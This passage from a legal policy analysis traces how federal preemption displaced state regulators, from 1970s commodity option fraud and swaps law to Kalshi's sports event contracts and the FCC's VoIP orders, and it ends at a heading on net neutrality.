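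State officials told GAO that neither method worked well. The staff who knew this kind of fraud worked for the state securities commissioners, who could act directly under state securities laws. The CFTC's alternatives usually required the state attorney general to bring a case, and that office had many other duties and less experience with such schemes. Few courts had considered a *parens patriae* suit in this area, and a senior CFTC enforcement official agreed that states would find it very difficult to remove fraudulent firms that way.

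Several state commissioners had concluded that trying to act against the sellers was a waste of time. They said sellers raised the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction as a defense because they thought they were more likely to escape the CFTC than the state. The CFTC had about 450 staff, while the SEC and the states together had 3,500 to 3,800 people working in securities regulation. State officials had an interest in recovering their powers, but GAO agreed that the other regulators were perhaps better equipped to control the problem.

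The law was somewhat less uniform than the commissioners thought. In *Black v. Corporation Division*, an Oregon appeals court upheld a state order over commodity sales that had begun in 1977, despite the seller's argument that only the CFTC had jurisdiction. Federal courts disagreed about whether a state could sue under the federal Act. But a state regulator had to litigate these questions in each case while the seller remained in business.

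### Lloyd, Carr

The best-known of these sellers was Lloyd, Carr & Co., which opened in Boston in mid-1976 and soon had offices in several other cities. In *Kelley v. Carr*, the District Court for the Western District of Michigan described how the firm worked. It recruited salespeople with no commodities experience, gave them scripts and paid them 10 percent of each sale. One branch manager walked the sales floor in a gorilla suit to encourage them. Staff at the Detroit office made more than 50,000 long-distance calls in one 30-day period, and they called some people every day for a month or more.

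Lloyd, Carr charged about $8,000 for an option that other firms in Michigan sold for about $2,500. Its salespeople said that commissions were 10 to 30 percent, but the total markup was 300 to 400 percent. They also said that 82 percent of customers had made money the year before. A manager at the firm testified that this figure referred to only about 200 customers in 1976 and was meant to suggest that they had not lost money.

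In this case federal rules existed, and the CFTC acted on them. It started proceedings in early 1977, and on August 1 it found that Lloyd, Carr was selling options without proper registration and ordered the firm to stop. Lloyd, Carr appealed, and a federal appeals court suspended the order during the appeal, so the sales calls continued.

Michigan's attorney general sued in state court on October 13, 1977, under the state's securities and consumer protection laws. The firm moved the case to federal court, where the CFTC joined on the state's side. On November 7, the judge temporarily barred the firm from deceiving customers. In December, he extended the order and required the firm to open its records. When CFTC staff visited the branches, managers refused to let them in, and several of the firm's leaders were later convicted of contempt.

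"James Carr", the firm's head, turned out to be Alan Abrahams, an escaped convict. According to Time's *But the CFTC will probably survive "sunset"*, the CFTC took almost a year to discover this. GAO had criticized the agency for not fingerprinting the people it registered, although this firm never obtained the registration it needed. Abrahams jumped bail, and the FBI arrested him at a Florida resort after a two-week search. Time put his customers' losses at perhaps $25 million in that article and at as much as $75 million in another from 1978, *Authorities seize "Carr's" Bermuda cash*.

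In *Kelley v. Carr* (1980), the Sixth Circuit decided that the federal trial court had never had jurisdiction over Michigan's claims. The order against the firm survived only because the CFTC had joined the case with its own claim. The judges did not decide whether the 1974 Act had preempted Michigan's laws, because Congress had settled the states' role by then.

### The 1978 ban and the return of some state power

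The CFTC gave up on regulating option sales in early 1978. On January 25 the commissioners voted unanimously to propose suspending sales of London options and of options written by American dealers. The director of enforcement told a hearing that the vast majority of option firms were engaging in fraud and ignoring the rules. New York's attorney general had wanted a ban for two years. Also in January, the CFTC told a Massachusetts court that it did not object to the state seeking an order against a seller under state consumer protection law. The commissioners gave final approval to the suspension in April, and sales had to stop on June 1.

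GAO blamed the CFTC's decision to permit option trading for creating "a regulatory vacuum", and most of the CFTC's commissioners and staff came to agree that an early ban would have done little harm. They believed that few firms had been selling options in 1975 and that the business grew once the CFTC signaled that it would regulate rather than prohibit it. Exclusive jurisdiction did not cause option fraud, which had flourished before 1974, when states were free to act. But in 1976 and 1977 it prevented some state officials from making up for the CFTC's mistake, even though they had found the sellers, had the staff to pursue them and in some cases had already sued.

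GAO recommended that Congress let states enforce their securities laws against option fraud unless doing so conflicted with the federal Act. Congress took a narrower step in the Futures Trading Act of 1978. It added section 6d, which lets a state's attorney general, securities administrator or other designated official sue in federal court for violations of the federal Act. The section, codified as *Jurisdiction of States* (1995), also preserves a state's power to use its general civil and criminal fraud laws in its own courts. State regulators regained a way to punish fraud after it happened, but they could not require option firms to register with them or follow state rules.

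The Futures Trading Act of 1982, which became law in January 1983, returned more power to the states. It let them apply their own laws to dealing outside registered exchanges and to people who should have registered with the CFTC but had not. A telephone seller like International Trading could no longer defeat a state securities regulator just by invoking the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. Federal law still preempted state law for trading on registered exchanges and for registered firms, as a legal history of the agency's jurisdiction in the *2026 Membership Book* explains. The CFTC did most of its supervision in those areas. Because of this division, the Kalshi cases depend on whether a contract trades on a registered exchange.

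### Why Congress overrode state gambling law

The 1982 division became a problem for banks as trading in swaps grew. A swap is a private contract in which two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or a borrower's credit. Banks mostly arranged swaps directly with customers, outside any exchange, so state law could now apply to them. Many states had old laws against gambling and "bucket shops", businesses that took bets on market prices without buying anything for the customer. California's version voids certain share contracts if the parties never intend to deliver the shares and plan only to pay each other the difference in price.

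A swap can look much like a bet covered by state gambling or bucket-shop laws, and if a court treated it as one, the losing party could refuse to pay. In 1992, with the stated aim of "legal certainty", Congress let the CFTC exempt swaps from most of the Commodity Exchange Act and overrode those state laws for the exempted swaps. The CFTC then exempted most swaps, according to GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act*.

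The Commodity Futures Modernization Act went further by excluding most privately negotiated derivatives between large or sophisticated parties from the CFTC's regulation in the statute itself, so the agency no longer had to grant an exemption. Congress passed it on December 15, 2000, and President Clinton signed it six days later (Kloner, *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*). The Act also overrode state and local gambling and bucket-shop laws for those contracts, but states kept their general laws against fraud. A parallel provision, which the U.S. Code prints under *Contract enforcement*, did the same for swaps offered by banks.

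### Credit default swaps and New York's plan

The buyer of a credit default swap makes regular payments to a seller, who promises to pay if a particular borrower defaults. The swap resembles insurance on a bond, except that the buyer need not own the bond. A buyer with no stake in the borrower holds a "naked" swap, and several people can hold swaps on the same debt. By 2008 the market had reached about $62 trillion, according to Mondaq's *New York Insurance Department Announces Change in Regulation of Credit Default Swaps*. That figure is the amount of debt the contracts covered, which is far more than anyone stood to lose.

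New York could have regulated these swaps before Congress acted. Its insurance department supervised the companies that guarantee bonds, and in an opinion of June 16, 2000, it decided that credit default swaps were not insurance. The federal statute, passed six months later, overrode gambling and bucket-shop laws but did not mention insurance law, so the department could arguably have reversed its opinion at any time.

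On September 22, 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, New York's insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, announced that from January 1, 2009, the state would treat a credit default swap as insurance if the buyer had a material interest in the debt it covered. Only licensed financial guaranty insurers would then be able to issue such swaps in New York, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *New York State to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps as Insurance* (2008). The department also planned to require these insurers to hold more capital and reserves, according to Insurance Journal's *New York to Begin Regulating Part of Credit Default Swap Market* (2008). Existing swaps would be exempt.

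New York did not regulate naked swaps. In testimony quoted by *New York Will Regulate Credit Default Swaps* (2008), Dinallo called them "a directional bet" on a company's creditworthiness. The 2000 Act had removed such bets from state control. Governor David Paterson asked the federal government to regulate the rest of the market. He said that swaps had played a major part in the troubles of the insurer American International Group (AIG), the investment bank Bear Stearns and the bond insurers, as PropertyCasualty360 reported in *Some Credit Default Swaps to Get New York Regulation* (2008).

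The plan never took effect, so no court had to decide whether the 2000 Act left room for a state to regulate swaps as insurance. On November 20, Dinallo told a House committee that New York would hold off because federal officials were making progress on oversight and on central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller and pay if either fails. *Partial Regulation Of Credit Default Swaps Suspended*, by Semaya, Broudy and Shapiro, describes the decision.

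### How much of the 2008 crisis can be blamed on the bar?

Critics of the 2000 Act argue that the old state laws would have prevented much of the speculation in credit derivatives. Their legal argument is reasonable for naked swaps, which came closest to the bets that those laws prohibited. Congress evidently took seriously the risk that the laws would apply to swaps, since it overrode them twice. The laws also did not depend on active enforcement by state officials, because a bank that lost on a swap could have raised a gambling statute as a defense, and its trading partners would have had to consider that before signing.

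The evidence that states would have used their powers is weak. California has had its current bucket-shop law since 1949, yet only a few reported cases mention it, according to *Does the Dodd-Frank Act Revive the CA Bucket Shop Law?* (2010). The post suggests that federal preemption is the likely reason. That may be true for recent decades, but it does not explain the scarcity of cases before Congress overrode such laws for swaps. New York's insurance department chose not to regulate credit default swaps when no federal statute barred it from doing so. Bond insurers were already under state supervision when they sold large numbers of these swaps.

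It is also hard to say what would have happened if Congress had left state law alone in 2000. The CFTC had already exempted most swaps by then, and those exemptions also protected them from state gambling laws, so the relevant comparison is with a market in which Congress had not acted in 1992 either. In that market, banks might have avoided naked swaps, moved the contracts to London, or lobbied for a federal law with some rules. If they had kept trading, gambling laws would have been a crude remedy, because those laws cancel a contract after someone has lost money on it and do not require the seller to hold enough capital to pay.

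AIG had this kind of problem. It had promised more than it could readily pay, which rules on capital and collateral would have directly addressed. A state insurance regulator could have imposed such rules on some swaps, as New York proposed to do, and the bar on state gambling laws had not prevented it from doing so. The bar probably helped the market in naked swaps grow, but there is no good basis for attributing a particular share of the losses to it. The lack of federal rules on sellers of swaps seems to have mattered more.

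### What Dodd-Frank changed and kept

A Senate bill of November 2009, S. 2763, would have ended the preemption of state gambling and bucket-shop laws, according to the Congressional Record entry *Commodities Futures Modernization Act*. Congress instead chose federal regulation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which repealed most of the exclusions from 2000 and set requirements for registration, reporting, capital and central clearing. The act divided swaps between the CFTC and the SEC. The CFTC received the larger share, including swaps on interest rates and commodities, while the SEC received swaps on the debt of a single company.

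States did not regain the authority they had lost. Dodd-Frank extended the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction to swaps, and the *2026 Membership Book* describes this grant as broader than the 1974 one because Congress gave states no shared authority over swaps that trade outside exchanges. Dodd-Frank also barred states from regulating swaps as insurance, which New York had announced plans to do two years earlier. States may still sue for fraud under their general laws, and under section 6d they may enforce the federal Act, although not against a registered exchange.

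State gambling laws are also barred for any swap that the CFTC exempts from federal requirements, so the agency could in principle free a class of swaps from both. Dodd-Frank defined "swap" broadly enough to include some contracts that pay out depending on an event, so companies such as Kalshi could later argue that the 2010 grant covers a bet on a football game.

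## Are prediction markets repeating the pattern?

A Kalshi contract on a football game pays one dollar if the named team wins and nothing if it loses. If the buyer pays 60 cents, a trader on the other side pays 40, and a clearinghouse holds the dollar until the game ends, then pays the winner. The price is a rough estimate of the team's chances, which is why exchanges that specialize in these contracts are called prediction markets. A sportsbook such as DraftKings sets its own odds and takes the other side of each bet. Kalshi instead matches traders with one another and charges a fee, though a customer who puts 60 cents on a team may not notice much difference.

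In the 1970s, states lost their authority over commodity options before the CFTC had written its main rules. New Jersey's experience with sports contracts looks similar, but two other appeals courts have since sided with the states, and prediction markets work under federal supervision that the London option dealers never had.

### How a sports contract gets onto an exchange

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 overrode state gambling laws for most private derivatives. It also ended the requirements that a new futures contract get the CFTC's approval and meet a public-interest standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. The Act instead let exchanges self-certify contracts, as Kalshi did with its sports contracts, and list them as early as the next business day. Exchanges may still ask for approval, but they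 have little reason to.

In 2010, Dodd-Frank brought back a limited public-interest test for event contracts only. Under this provision, which lawyers call the special rule, the CFTC may prohibit a contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves gaming, war, terrorism, assassination, activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or anything similar that the CFTC adds by regulation. Congress did not define "gaming". Senator Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the agriculture committee, told the Senate that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl would be "used solely for gambling".

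The statute does not require the CFTC to review any contract. On paper, the agency's 2011 regulation, Rule 40.11, went further and barred exchanges from listing contracts involving the five subjects Congress had named. But Cahill points out that the rule neither defined those subjects nor required the statute's public-interest analysis, so nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. One could read it as a flat ban, which would have made every sports contract illegal from the start, or as a list of contracts the agency might choose to examine.

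The CFTC used its power to block one exchange's political contracts in 2012, and in 2023 it blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, and its lawyers argued that "gaming" refers to games, so the word covered the Super Bowl but not an election. A federal judge in Washington ruled for Kalshi in September 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025. By then Kalshi had been selling contracts on football games for four months.

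### Is there a federal rule now?

In May 2024, the CFTC proposed to treat every contract on the listed subjects as contrary to the public interest, without examining contracts one by one. Its definition of gaming included elections as well as sports, so the rule would have barred most sports and political contracts. The CFTC withdrew the proposal on February 4, 2026, after Michael Selig became chairman in December 2025. In March it asked the public how it should regulate prediction markets.

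The CFTC published a new proposal on June 10. It gave the agency 90 days to complete a review of a contract that might involve a listed subject, and it required a specific finding that the contract was against the public interest before the agency could prohibit it. The proposal would have prohibited little that anyone was selling. It left alone the products behind the industry's growth, including contracts on who wins a game, by how much, and how individual players perform. Front Office Sports (2026) reported that the CFTC was skeptical of contracts on the next pitch, on referees' decisions and on sports below college level, which the main platforms did not offer. According to InGame, state gambling regulators generally ban such bets already.

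The 90-day limit applies to the agency's review, not to trading. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* warned that an exchange could list a contract that the CFTC would later find contrary to the public interest. A 90-day review of a contract on a single game would usually end long after the game, so the CFTC can realistically control these contracts only by ruling on whole types of contract.

The final rule that the CFTC approved on December 4, 2026, takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, in February 2027 at the earliest. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed 2026) describes a two-step test. The agency first asks whether a contract involves a listed activity, which is true only if the payout depends on something that happens within that activity. If so, the agency decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest.

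The final rule settles the dispute over Rule 40.11 in the exchanges' favor, because opponents can no longer argue that the regulation bans contracts on listed subjects outright. Federal law will now establish which event contracts an exchange may offer, almost two years after Kalshi started selling sports contracts nationwide. According to CFTC figures that Gayed quotes from the final rule, sports contracts reached about $6 billion in volume across 1.55 million customer accounts in December 2025. That averages nearly $3,900 per account, although professional traders probably generated much of the volume. Another $545 million went into combination contracts, which, like a sportsbook's parlays, pay the buyer only if several things all happen.

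For comparison, Americans legally bet about $150 billion with sportsbooks in all of 2024. The figures are not equivalent, because exchange volume includes contracts that traders resell before the game ends. Even so, prediction markets appear to have become a serious competitor to state-licensed betting before the federal government decided how to judge their main product.

### The CFTC against the states

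The CFTC defended its exclusive jurisdiction faster than it wrote its rules, as it had in 1975. In April 2026 it sued Arizona, Connecticut and Illinois, which had tried to stop exchanges from offering sports contracts to their residents. By June it was suing six states, and in October it added Utah. It asked courts to stop the states from enforcing gambling laws while its own decision on sports contracts was still a proposal.

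The CFTC also tried to strengthen its legal position by changing definitions. On October 9 it issued a rule removing licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to that definition (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reported that the aim was to confirm that the CFTC, not the states, has exclusive jurisdiction over prediction markets.

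### Three questions for the appeals courts

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled for Kalshi on April 6, 2026. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, California and other western states, ruled against Kalshi on August 28, and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Tennessee, Michigan and Kentucky, did the same on September 25. The dispute is over whether the contracts are swaps, how much state law the federal statute displaces, and what its savings clauses preserve.

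**Are the contracts swaps?** The CFTC has had exclusive jurisdiction over swaps since 2010. The statutory definition includes a contract that pays out depending on whether an event happens, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi argues that a football game easily qualifies because the result affects broadcasters, sponsors, hotels and bars. The word "potential" makes the test easier to meet. The Third Circuit majority accepted that the contracts are swaps.

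The states answer that this reading is far too broad. If a bet on a game is a swap when Kalshi sells it, the same bet would seem to be a swap when DraftKings sells it. Federal law forbids ordinary customers to trade swaps anywhere except on a registered exchange, so Kalshi's reading would have made every state-licensed sportsbook illegal. Nobody in Congress seems to have noticed that the 2010 law would do this, and eight years later the Supreme Court held in *Murphy* that states were free to legalize sports betting.

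Andrew Gordon, a federal trial judge in Nevada, relied in 2025 on a narrower point about wording. He reasoned that a swap can depend on whether an event such as a game takes place, but not on its outcome, such as who wins. The distinction is hard to maintain, because one can call a team's victory an event too. It would also seem to exclude contracts on who wins an election.

The CFTC's October rule on sportsbooks looks like a response to the broader objection. If licensed sportsbooks are outside the definition of "swap," Kalshi's reading no longer makes them illegal. Judges do not have to accept the agency's view of an unclear statute, but Dodd-Frank directed the CFTC and the SEC to define "swap" further, so the agency can argue that Congress gave it some discretion over the definition. The states can reply that an agency that has to write an exception for an entire legal industry has probably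 misread the definition. The statute's wording favors Kalshi, although the consequences of its reading support the states' position.

Judges disagree about how broad the preempted field is. The Third Circuit majority defined it by where the trading happens, while Judge Roth, in dissent, looked to the subject of the state's law, which is gambling. Adam Abelson, a federal judge in Maryland, took an approach like Roth's when he refused to protect Kalshi in August 2025. He reasoned that gambling is a traditional subject of state law and found no clear sign that Congress meant to displace state authority over it.

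The Commodity Exchange Act's express override of state gambling laws covers exempted swaps but does not mention contracts on registered exchanges. The states conclude that Congress knew how to override gambling laws and chose not to do so for exchanges. Kalshi argues that Congress had no need to, because the 1974 grant of exclusive jurisdiction already kept states from regulating exchange trading.

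The special rule is just as ambiguous. Kalshi takes it as evidence that Congress assigned the decision about gaming contracts to the CFTC, while the states take it as evidence that Congress wanted such contracts kept off exchanges. Senator Lincoln's remarks support the states, as does Kalshi's own position in the election case, when it needed "gaming" to mean sports.

Some old state gambling laws could reach a wheat future that neither party means to settle with wheat, yet almost everyone agrees that a state may not apply those laws to a wheat future on a registered exchange. The Act must therefore displace some gambling law. The dispute is whether it also protects a contract whose subject is the very thing that state gambling laws regulate. The case for protecting such contracts is weaker than the Third Circuit majority allowed. The Act protects wheat futures because farmers and millers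 use them to manage business risk, but few of the 1.55 million accounts that traded sports contracts in December 2025 can have belonged to people with a commercial stake in a game.

Kalshi also argued that it could not obey both federal and state law. Federal rules require an exchange to give traders impartial access, and Kalshi said it would break them if it turned New Jersey residents away. The states reply that this requirement prevents an exchange from favoring some traders over others, and that obeying a state's gambling laws is not favoritism. Sportsbooks already use location checks to block customers in states where they have no license.

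The Third Circuit majority gave the Act's general savings clause no effect on registered exchanges. The states object that this reading leaves the clause with almost no effect at all, because it preserves their authority only where the federal grant of jurisdiction never applied. They argue that the clause protects state laws, such as gambling laws, that have a different purpose from federal derivatives law.

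Kalshi relies on provisions that Congress added later, which let states police dealing outside registered exchanges and use their general fraud laws. It argues that Congress would not have needed to list these powers if states could already apply any law to exchange trading. Kalshi has the stronger argument on this point. But a savings clause matters only if a court first decides that the federal grant of jurisdiction covers the conduct, so the first two questions are more important.

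### The petition to the Supreme Court

On September 2, five days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision. The justices often take a case when appeals courts disagree about a federal statute, and the Sixth Circuit's ruling has since deepened the split. The docket in the Supreme Court's *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026), No. 26-299, lists eleven briefs from outside parties. Ohio filed one for itself, 38 other states and the District of Columbia. Others came from 145 Indian tribes and tribal organizations, the National Football League and the casino industry's main trade association. Christopher Dodd, the former senator whose name is on the Dodd-Frank Act, also filed one, as did Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it wrote Rule 40.11.

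Kalshi has obtained two extensions of its deadline to respond, which is now December 7, 2026. The justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case. If they agree to in January, they could rule by the summer of 2027. If they agree later, the case would probably run into the following term, and the law would differ across the country until they ruled.

### Which protections are missing?

If the Third Circuit is right, New Jersey's gambling laws do not apply to sports contracts on an exchange. Determining whether that leaves a regulatory gap requires examining the protections one at a time.

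A registered exchange has substantial federal duties. It may not list contracts that are easy to manipulate, and it must watch for abusive trading. Federal law prohibits fraud, including some misuse of inside information, so a player who bets on a game he plans to lose could face a federal case. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. This could make suspicious trades easier to trace.

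Customers' money is also safer than it was in the London options market, because the clearinghouse holds the full payout from the start. But Kalshi's customers can deal with the clearinghouse directly, without a broker. In a December 2025 request for comment, CFTC staff (2025) wrote that the benefits brokers provide are "either absent or different in nature" in such markets. Caroline Pham, then acting chairman, said in a statement carried by Mondo Visione that there are no brokers to protect customers' funds or to guard against abusive sales and marketing. Some customers do use a broker, such as Robinhood.

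A year later, on December 3, 2026, the CFTC responded with a 226-page proposal outlining possible limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and the use of credit cards. It approved the final rule the next day. The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026), and the agency then has no duty to finish the rulemaking. Many states already regulate sportsbook advertising and bonuses, and some, including Massachusetts, forbid betting with a credit card.

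Federal law has nothing comparable to state rules specific to gambling. Most states with legal sports betting, including New Jersey, require customers to be at least 21. The CFTC sets no minimum age, and Kalshi accepts customers at 18. New Jersey requires sportsbooks to let people ban themselves from betting and to offer limits on deposits and losses. Kalshi offers some similar tools voluntarily and could withdraw them. State lists of people who have banned themselves do not bind exchanges, so someone who joins New Jersey's list to stop betting on football can still buy a football contract.

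Gambling taxes have no federal replacement either. New Jersey takes 19.75 percent of online sportsbooks' revenue and New York takes 51 percent. Exchanges pay ordinary business taxes but not these, which gives them a cost advantage over companies that follow state law. These taxes are not safety rules, though some states use part of the money to treat gambling addiction.

| State rule for sportsbooks | Federal counterpart for exchanges, December 2026 |
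|---|---|
| Protection against fixed games and inside betting | In force |
| Security of customers' money | In force, through full collateral |
| Limits on which bets are allowed | Final rule approved, not yet in effect |
| Limits on advertising, bonuses and credit cards | Proposed |
| Minimum age of 21 in most states | None in force |
| Self-exclusion and betting limits | None in force |
| Tax on gambling revenue | None |

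The table shows a partial gap. The federal rules were written for people trading in markets, mainly to keep prices honest and make sure winners get paid. They do not treat a customer's steady losses as a problem as long as the market is fair, but state gambling laws do, which is why those laws include age limits and self-exclusion. Neither set of rules can replace the other, and someone who buys a football contract in New Jersey is now covered only by the federal rules.

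The December rule is unlikely to change this, because it concerns which contracts an exchange may list, not who may buy them. It may make the states' position harder. Until now, Kalshi has had to argue from the CFTC's jurisdiction and an unused regulation. Once the rule is in effect, Kalshi can say that the agency considered sports contracts and chose to let them trade. In its preemption cases, the Supreme Court gives such a decision more weight than silence. However, the rule does not decide the prior question of whether Congress gave the CFTC sole authority over sports betting on exchanges. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* made the same point about the June proposal.

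The gap also varies by region, which the one in the 1970s mostly did not. A Kalshi contract can be a federally protected derivative in Philadelphia and an unlicensed bet in Cleveland, because Kalshi cannot rely on the preemption argument that succeeded in New Jersey in states covered by the Ninth and Sixth Circuits. Those states can try to enforce their age limits, licensing rules and taxes.

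## How did internet calls escape state regulators when broadband did not?

The CFTC claims authority over event contracts under a statute that makes it the only regulator of trading on registered exchanges. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has no such exclusive authority over telecommunications, because the Communications Act of 1934 divides authority between the FCC and the states. When the FCC has wanted to free an industry from state as well as federal rules, it has needed some other basis for overriding the states. It succeeded with internet telephone calls in 2004 but failed with broadband in 2019, mainly because it had first declared that it had little power to regulate broadband itself.

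### How the Communications Act divides authority

The Act gives the FCC exclusive jurisdiction over interstate and foreign communication and leaves carriers' intrastate service to the states. Minnesota can regulate a call from Minneapolis to Duluth, and the FCC regulates a call from Minneapolis to Chicago. Both governments normally regulate a company that carries both kinds of call. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court recognized what lawyers call the impossibility exception. If a service's interstate and intrastate parts cannot practically be separated, the FCC may preempt a state rule that would interfere with its lawful regulation of the interstate part.

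The Act also distinguishes telecommunications services from information services, using definitions that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 added to the 1934 statute. A company offers a telecommunications service, such as ordinary telephone service, if it sells the public the transmission of information between points the user chooses, without changing the information's form or content. Title II of the 1934 statute makes such a company a common carrier, which must charge reasonable prices and may not discriminate unreasonably among customers. An information service, such as email, lets users store, transform or retrieve information over telecommunications, and Title II does not apply to it.

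Since the 1970s the FCC has had a policy of leaving information services largely alone, on the theory that a competitive market would serve customers better than licensing and price rules. It has a limited power, known as ancillary authority, to regulate them when needed to carry out its other duties under the Act, but has seldom used it.

The Act makes some kinds of non-regulation binding on the states. If the FCC stops applying a Title II requirement to a telecommunications service, a step called forbearance, states may not keep applying it. Another section bars states from regulating mobile phone companies' prices or entry into the market. The Act has no similar provision for information services.

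### Minnesota and Vonage

Vonage sold a service that let people make and receive phone calls over any broadband connection. The technology, voice over Internet protocol (VoIP), sends speech as packets of data instead of holding a circuit open for each call. In September 2003 Minnesota's Public Utilities Commission ordered Vonage to comply with the state's telephone laws, which would have required it to obtain a license, file its prices and terms with the state, and provide and help pay for 911 service. A month later a federal trial judge blocked the order in *Vonage Holdings Corp. v. Minnesota Public Utilities Commission* (2003), finding that Vonage offered an information service. Minnesota appealed, and Vonage asked the FCC to step in.

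The FCC preempted Minnesota's order in November 2004 without deciding which class the service belonged to. In *Vonage Holdings Corporation Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2004), the FCC relied first on the impossibility exception. Vonage had more than 275,000 subscribers, who could use the service from any broadband connection in the world, and the company could not tell where they were. The FCC considered using a customer's phone number or billing address to identify calls within Minnesota, but both would often be wrong. Someone in Florida could choose a Minnesota number, and someone with a Minnesota address could call home from New York.

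The FCC then had to show that Minnesota's rules conflicted with federal policy, and it argued that they did under either classification. If Vonage sold a telecommunications service, the rules conflicted with the FCC's earlier decision to abolish licensing and price-list requirements for small competitive carriers, which it made because it thought those requirements slowed competition. If Vonage sold an information service, the rules conflicted with the policy of not regulating such services. The FCC also relied on section 230 of the Act, in which Congress declared a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

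The order left some state protections in place. It dealt with regulation of Vonage as a telephone company and took no position on Minnesota's general laws on taxes, fraud and advertising. The FCC said it would settle the remaining questions, including how to classify Vonage's service, in a broader proceeding on internet-based services that it had opened earlier that year.

Three state utility commissions and a consumer group challenged the order. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, upheld it in March 2007 in *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission*. The judges thought it sensible to skip the question of how to classify the service if the answer would not change the result. They deferred heavily to the FCC's finding that it was impractical to separate in-state from interstate calls, but warned that better technology for locating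 callers could undermine the preemption.

The ruling did not cover the "fixed" VoIP that cable companies sell, which works only at the customer's home, so the company knows where its customer is. The FCC had predicted in its order that it would preempt state regulation of cable VoIP too. New York objected, but the judges declined to rule on a prediction. By then the FCC had said that a company able to track where its calls begin and end would lose the protection of the Vonage order.

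### A question the FCC never answered

The FCC did not decide in its 2004 proceeding whether VoIP is a telecommunications service, and it noted in a major 2011 order that it still had not. Meanwhile, more than half the state legislatures passed laws limiting their own utility commissions' power over internet calls, so federal preemption was not the only reason state regulation receded.

Minnesota tried again with Charter, a cable company that had moved its VoIP customers to a new affiliate to reduce its obligations under state law. The state commission held that the service was still subject to its telephone rules, and Charter sued. The FCC filed a brief supporting Charter but said that it had "not yet resolved" how to classify the service. After waiting more than a decade for the agency to decide, the Eighth Circuit decided the question itself in *Charter Advanced Services (MN), LLC v. Lange*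 (2018).

Charter's equipment converts calls between the internet's format and that of the old telephone network. Two of the three judges held that this transformed the customer's information, which made the service an information service. The court's 2007 opinion had stated that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with the federal policy of non-regulation, so the classification was enough to preempt Minnesota's rules and the judges did not need the impossibility exception.

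Judge Grasz dissented. He pointed out that a caller's speech reaches the other phone unchanged. The FCC had ruled in 2004 that AT&T was selling a telecommunications service when it carried ordinary calls over internet lines in the middle of its network. Grasz thought Charter's service differed in practice only because the first converter box was inside the customer's home, so a phone company could escape regulation by moving the box there. His argument is persuasive as a reading of the definitions, since the 1996 Act defines a telecommunications service "regardless of the facilities used".

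In October 2019, the Supreme Court declined Minnesota's request to review the decision. In *Lipschultz v. Charter Advanced Services* (2019), Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed that this was the wrong case to hear but questioned the decision's basis. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal "Laws", and he doubted that a policy counts as one, especially a policy of not regulating. He noted that such a policy is probably not even a final agency decision, and that letting it preempt state law would let the executive branch make law "by declining to act". Minnesota had not clearly challenged the idea that such a policy can preempt state law, so no court had tested it in the case. The Eighth Circuit's ruling still binds federal courts in its seven states.

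Elsewhere the status of fixed VoIP is less certain. In 2012 California's legislature barred its utility commission from regulating internet calls, but the ban expired at the start of 2020, and in 2024 the commission adopted a licensing system for companies that sell the service.

### What federal rules did apply to internet calls?

The most serious gap was in emergency calls. The FCC displaced Minnesota's 911 requirement in November 2004, and its own requirement did not take full effect until about a year later. In February 2005, a Houston teenager could not reach 911 through her family's Vonage phone while intruders shot and wounded her parents. Texas sued Vonage under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company had not made clear the limits of its 911 service.

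In June 2005 the FCC ordered VoIP companies that connect to the telephone network to provide 911 service. Because the companies could not locate callers automatically, the FCC required customers to register an address and companies to let them update it. In 2008 Congress wrote the 911 requirement into law and confirmed that states could charge VoIP customers 911 fees.

In 2006, the FCC required internet calling companies to contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for rural and poor customers. Contributions depend on interstate revenue, so the FCC had to divide the service into interstate and in-state parts, which it had earlier called impractical. It let companies treat 64.9 percent of their revenue as interstate. Nebraska then tried to collect for its own fund from the remaining 35.1 percent. The Eighth Circuit blocked the charge, according to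 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2009), because the impossibility exception gave the FCC sole jurisdiction over services like Vonage's. The FCC had supported Nebraska in the case, and in 2010 it ruled that states could collect such charges in the future.

The FCC and Congress have since required internet calling companies to support law enforcement wiretaps, protect the privacy of customer records, provide access for disabled people, let customers keep their numbers when they change companies, and give notice before ending service. In December 2025 the FCC changed what companies must certify to obtain phone numbers directly (Rupy, *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers*). These federal rules cover most of the obvious public safety concerns, but they include no equivalent to state licensing, service-quality standards or price review. Competition from mobile phones makes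 price review less important than it was when each town had one telephone company.

### The attempt to bar state net neutrality rules

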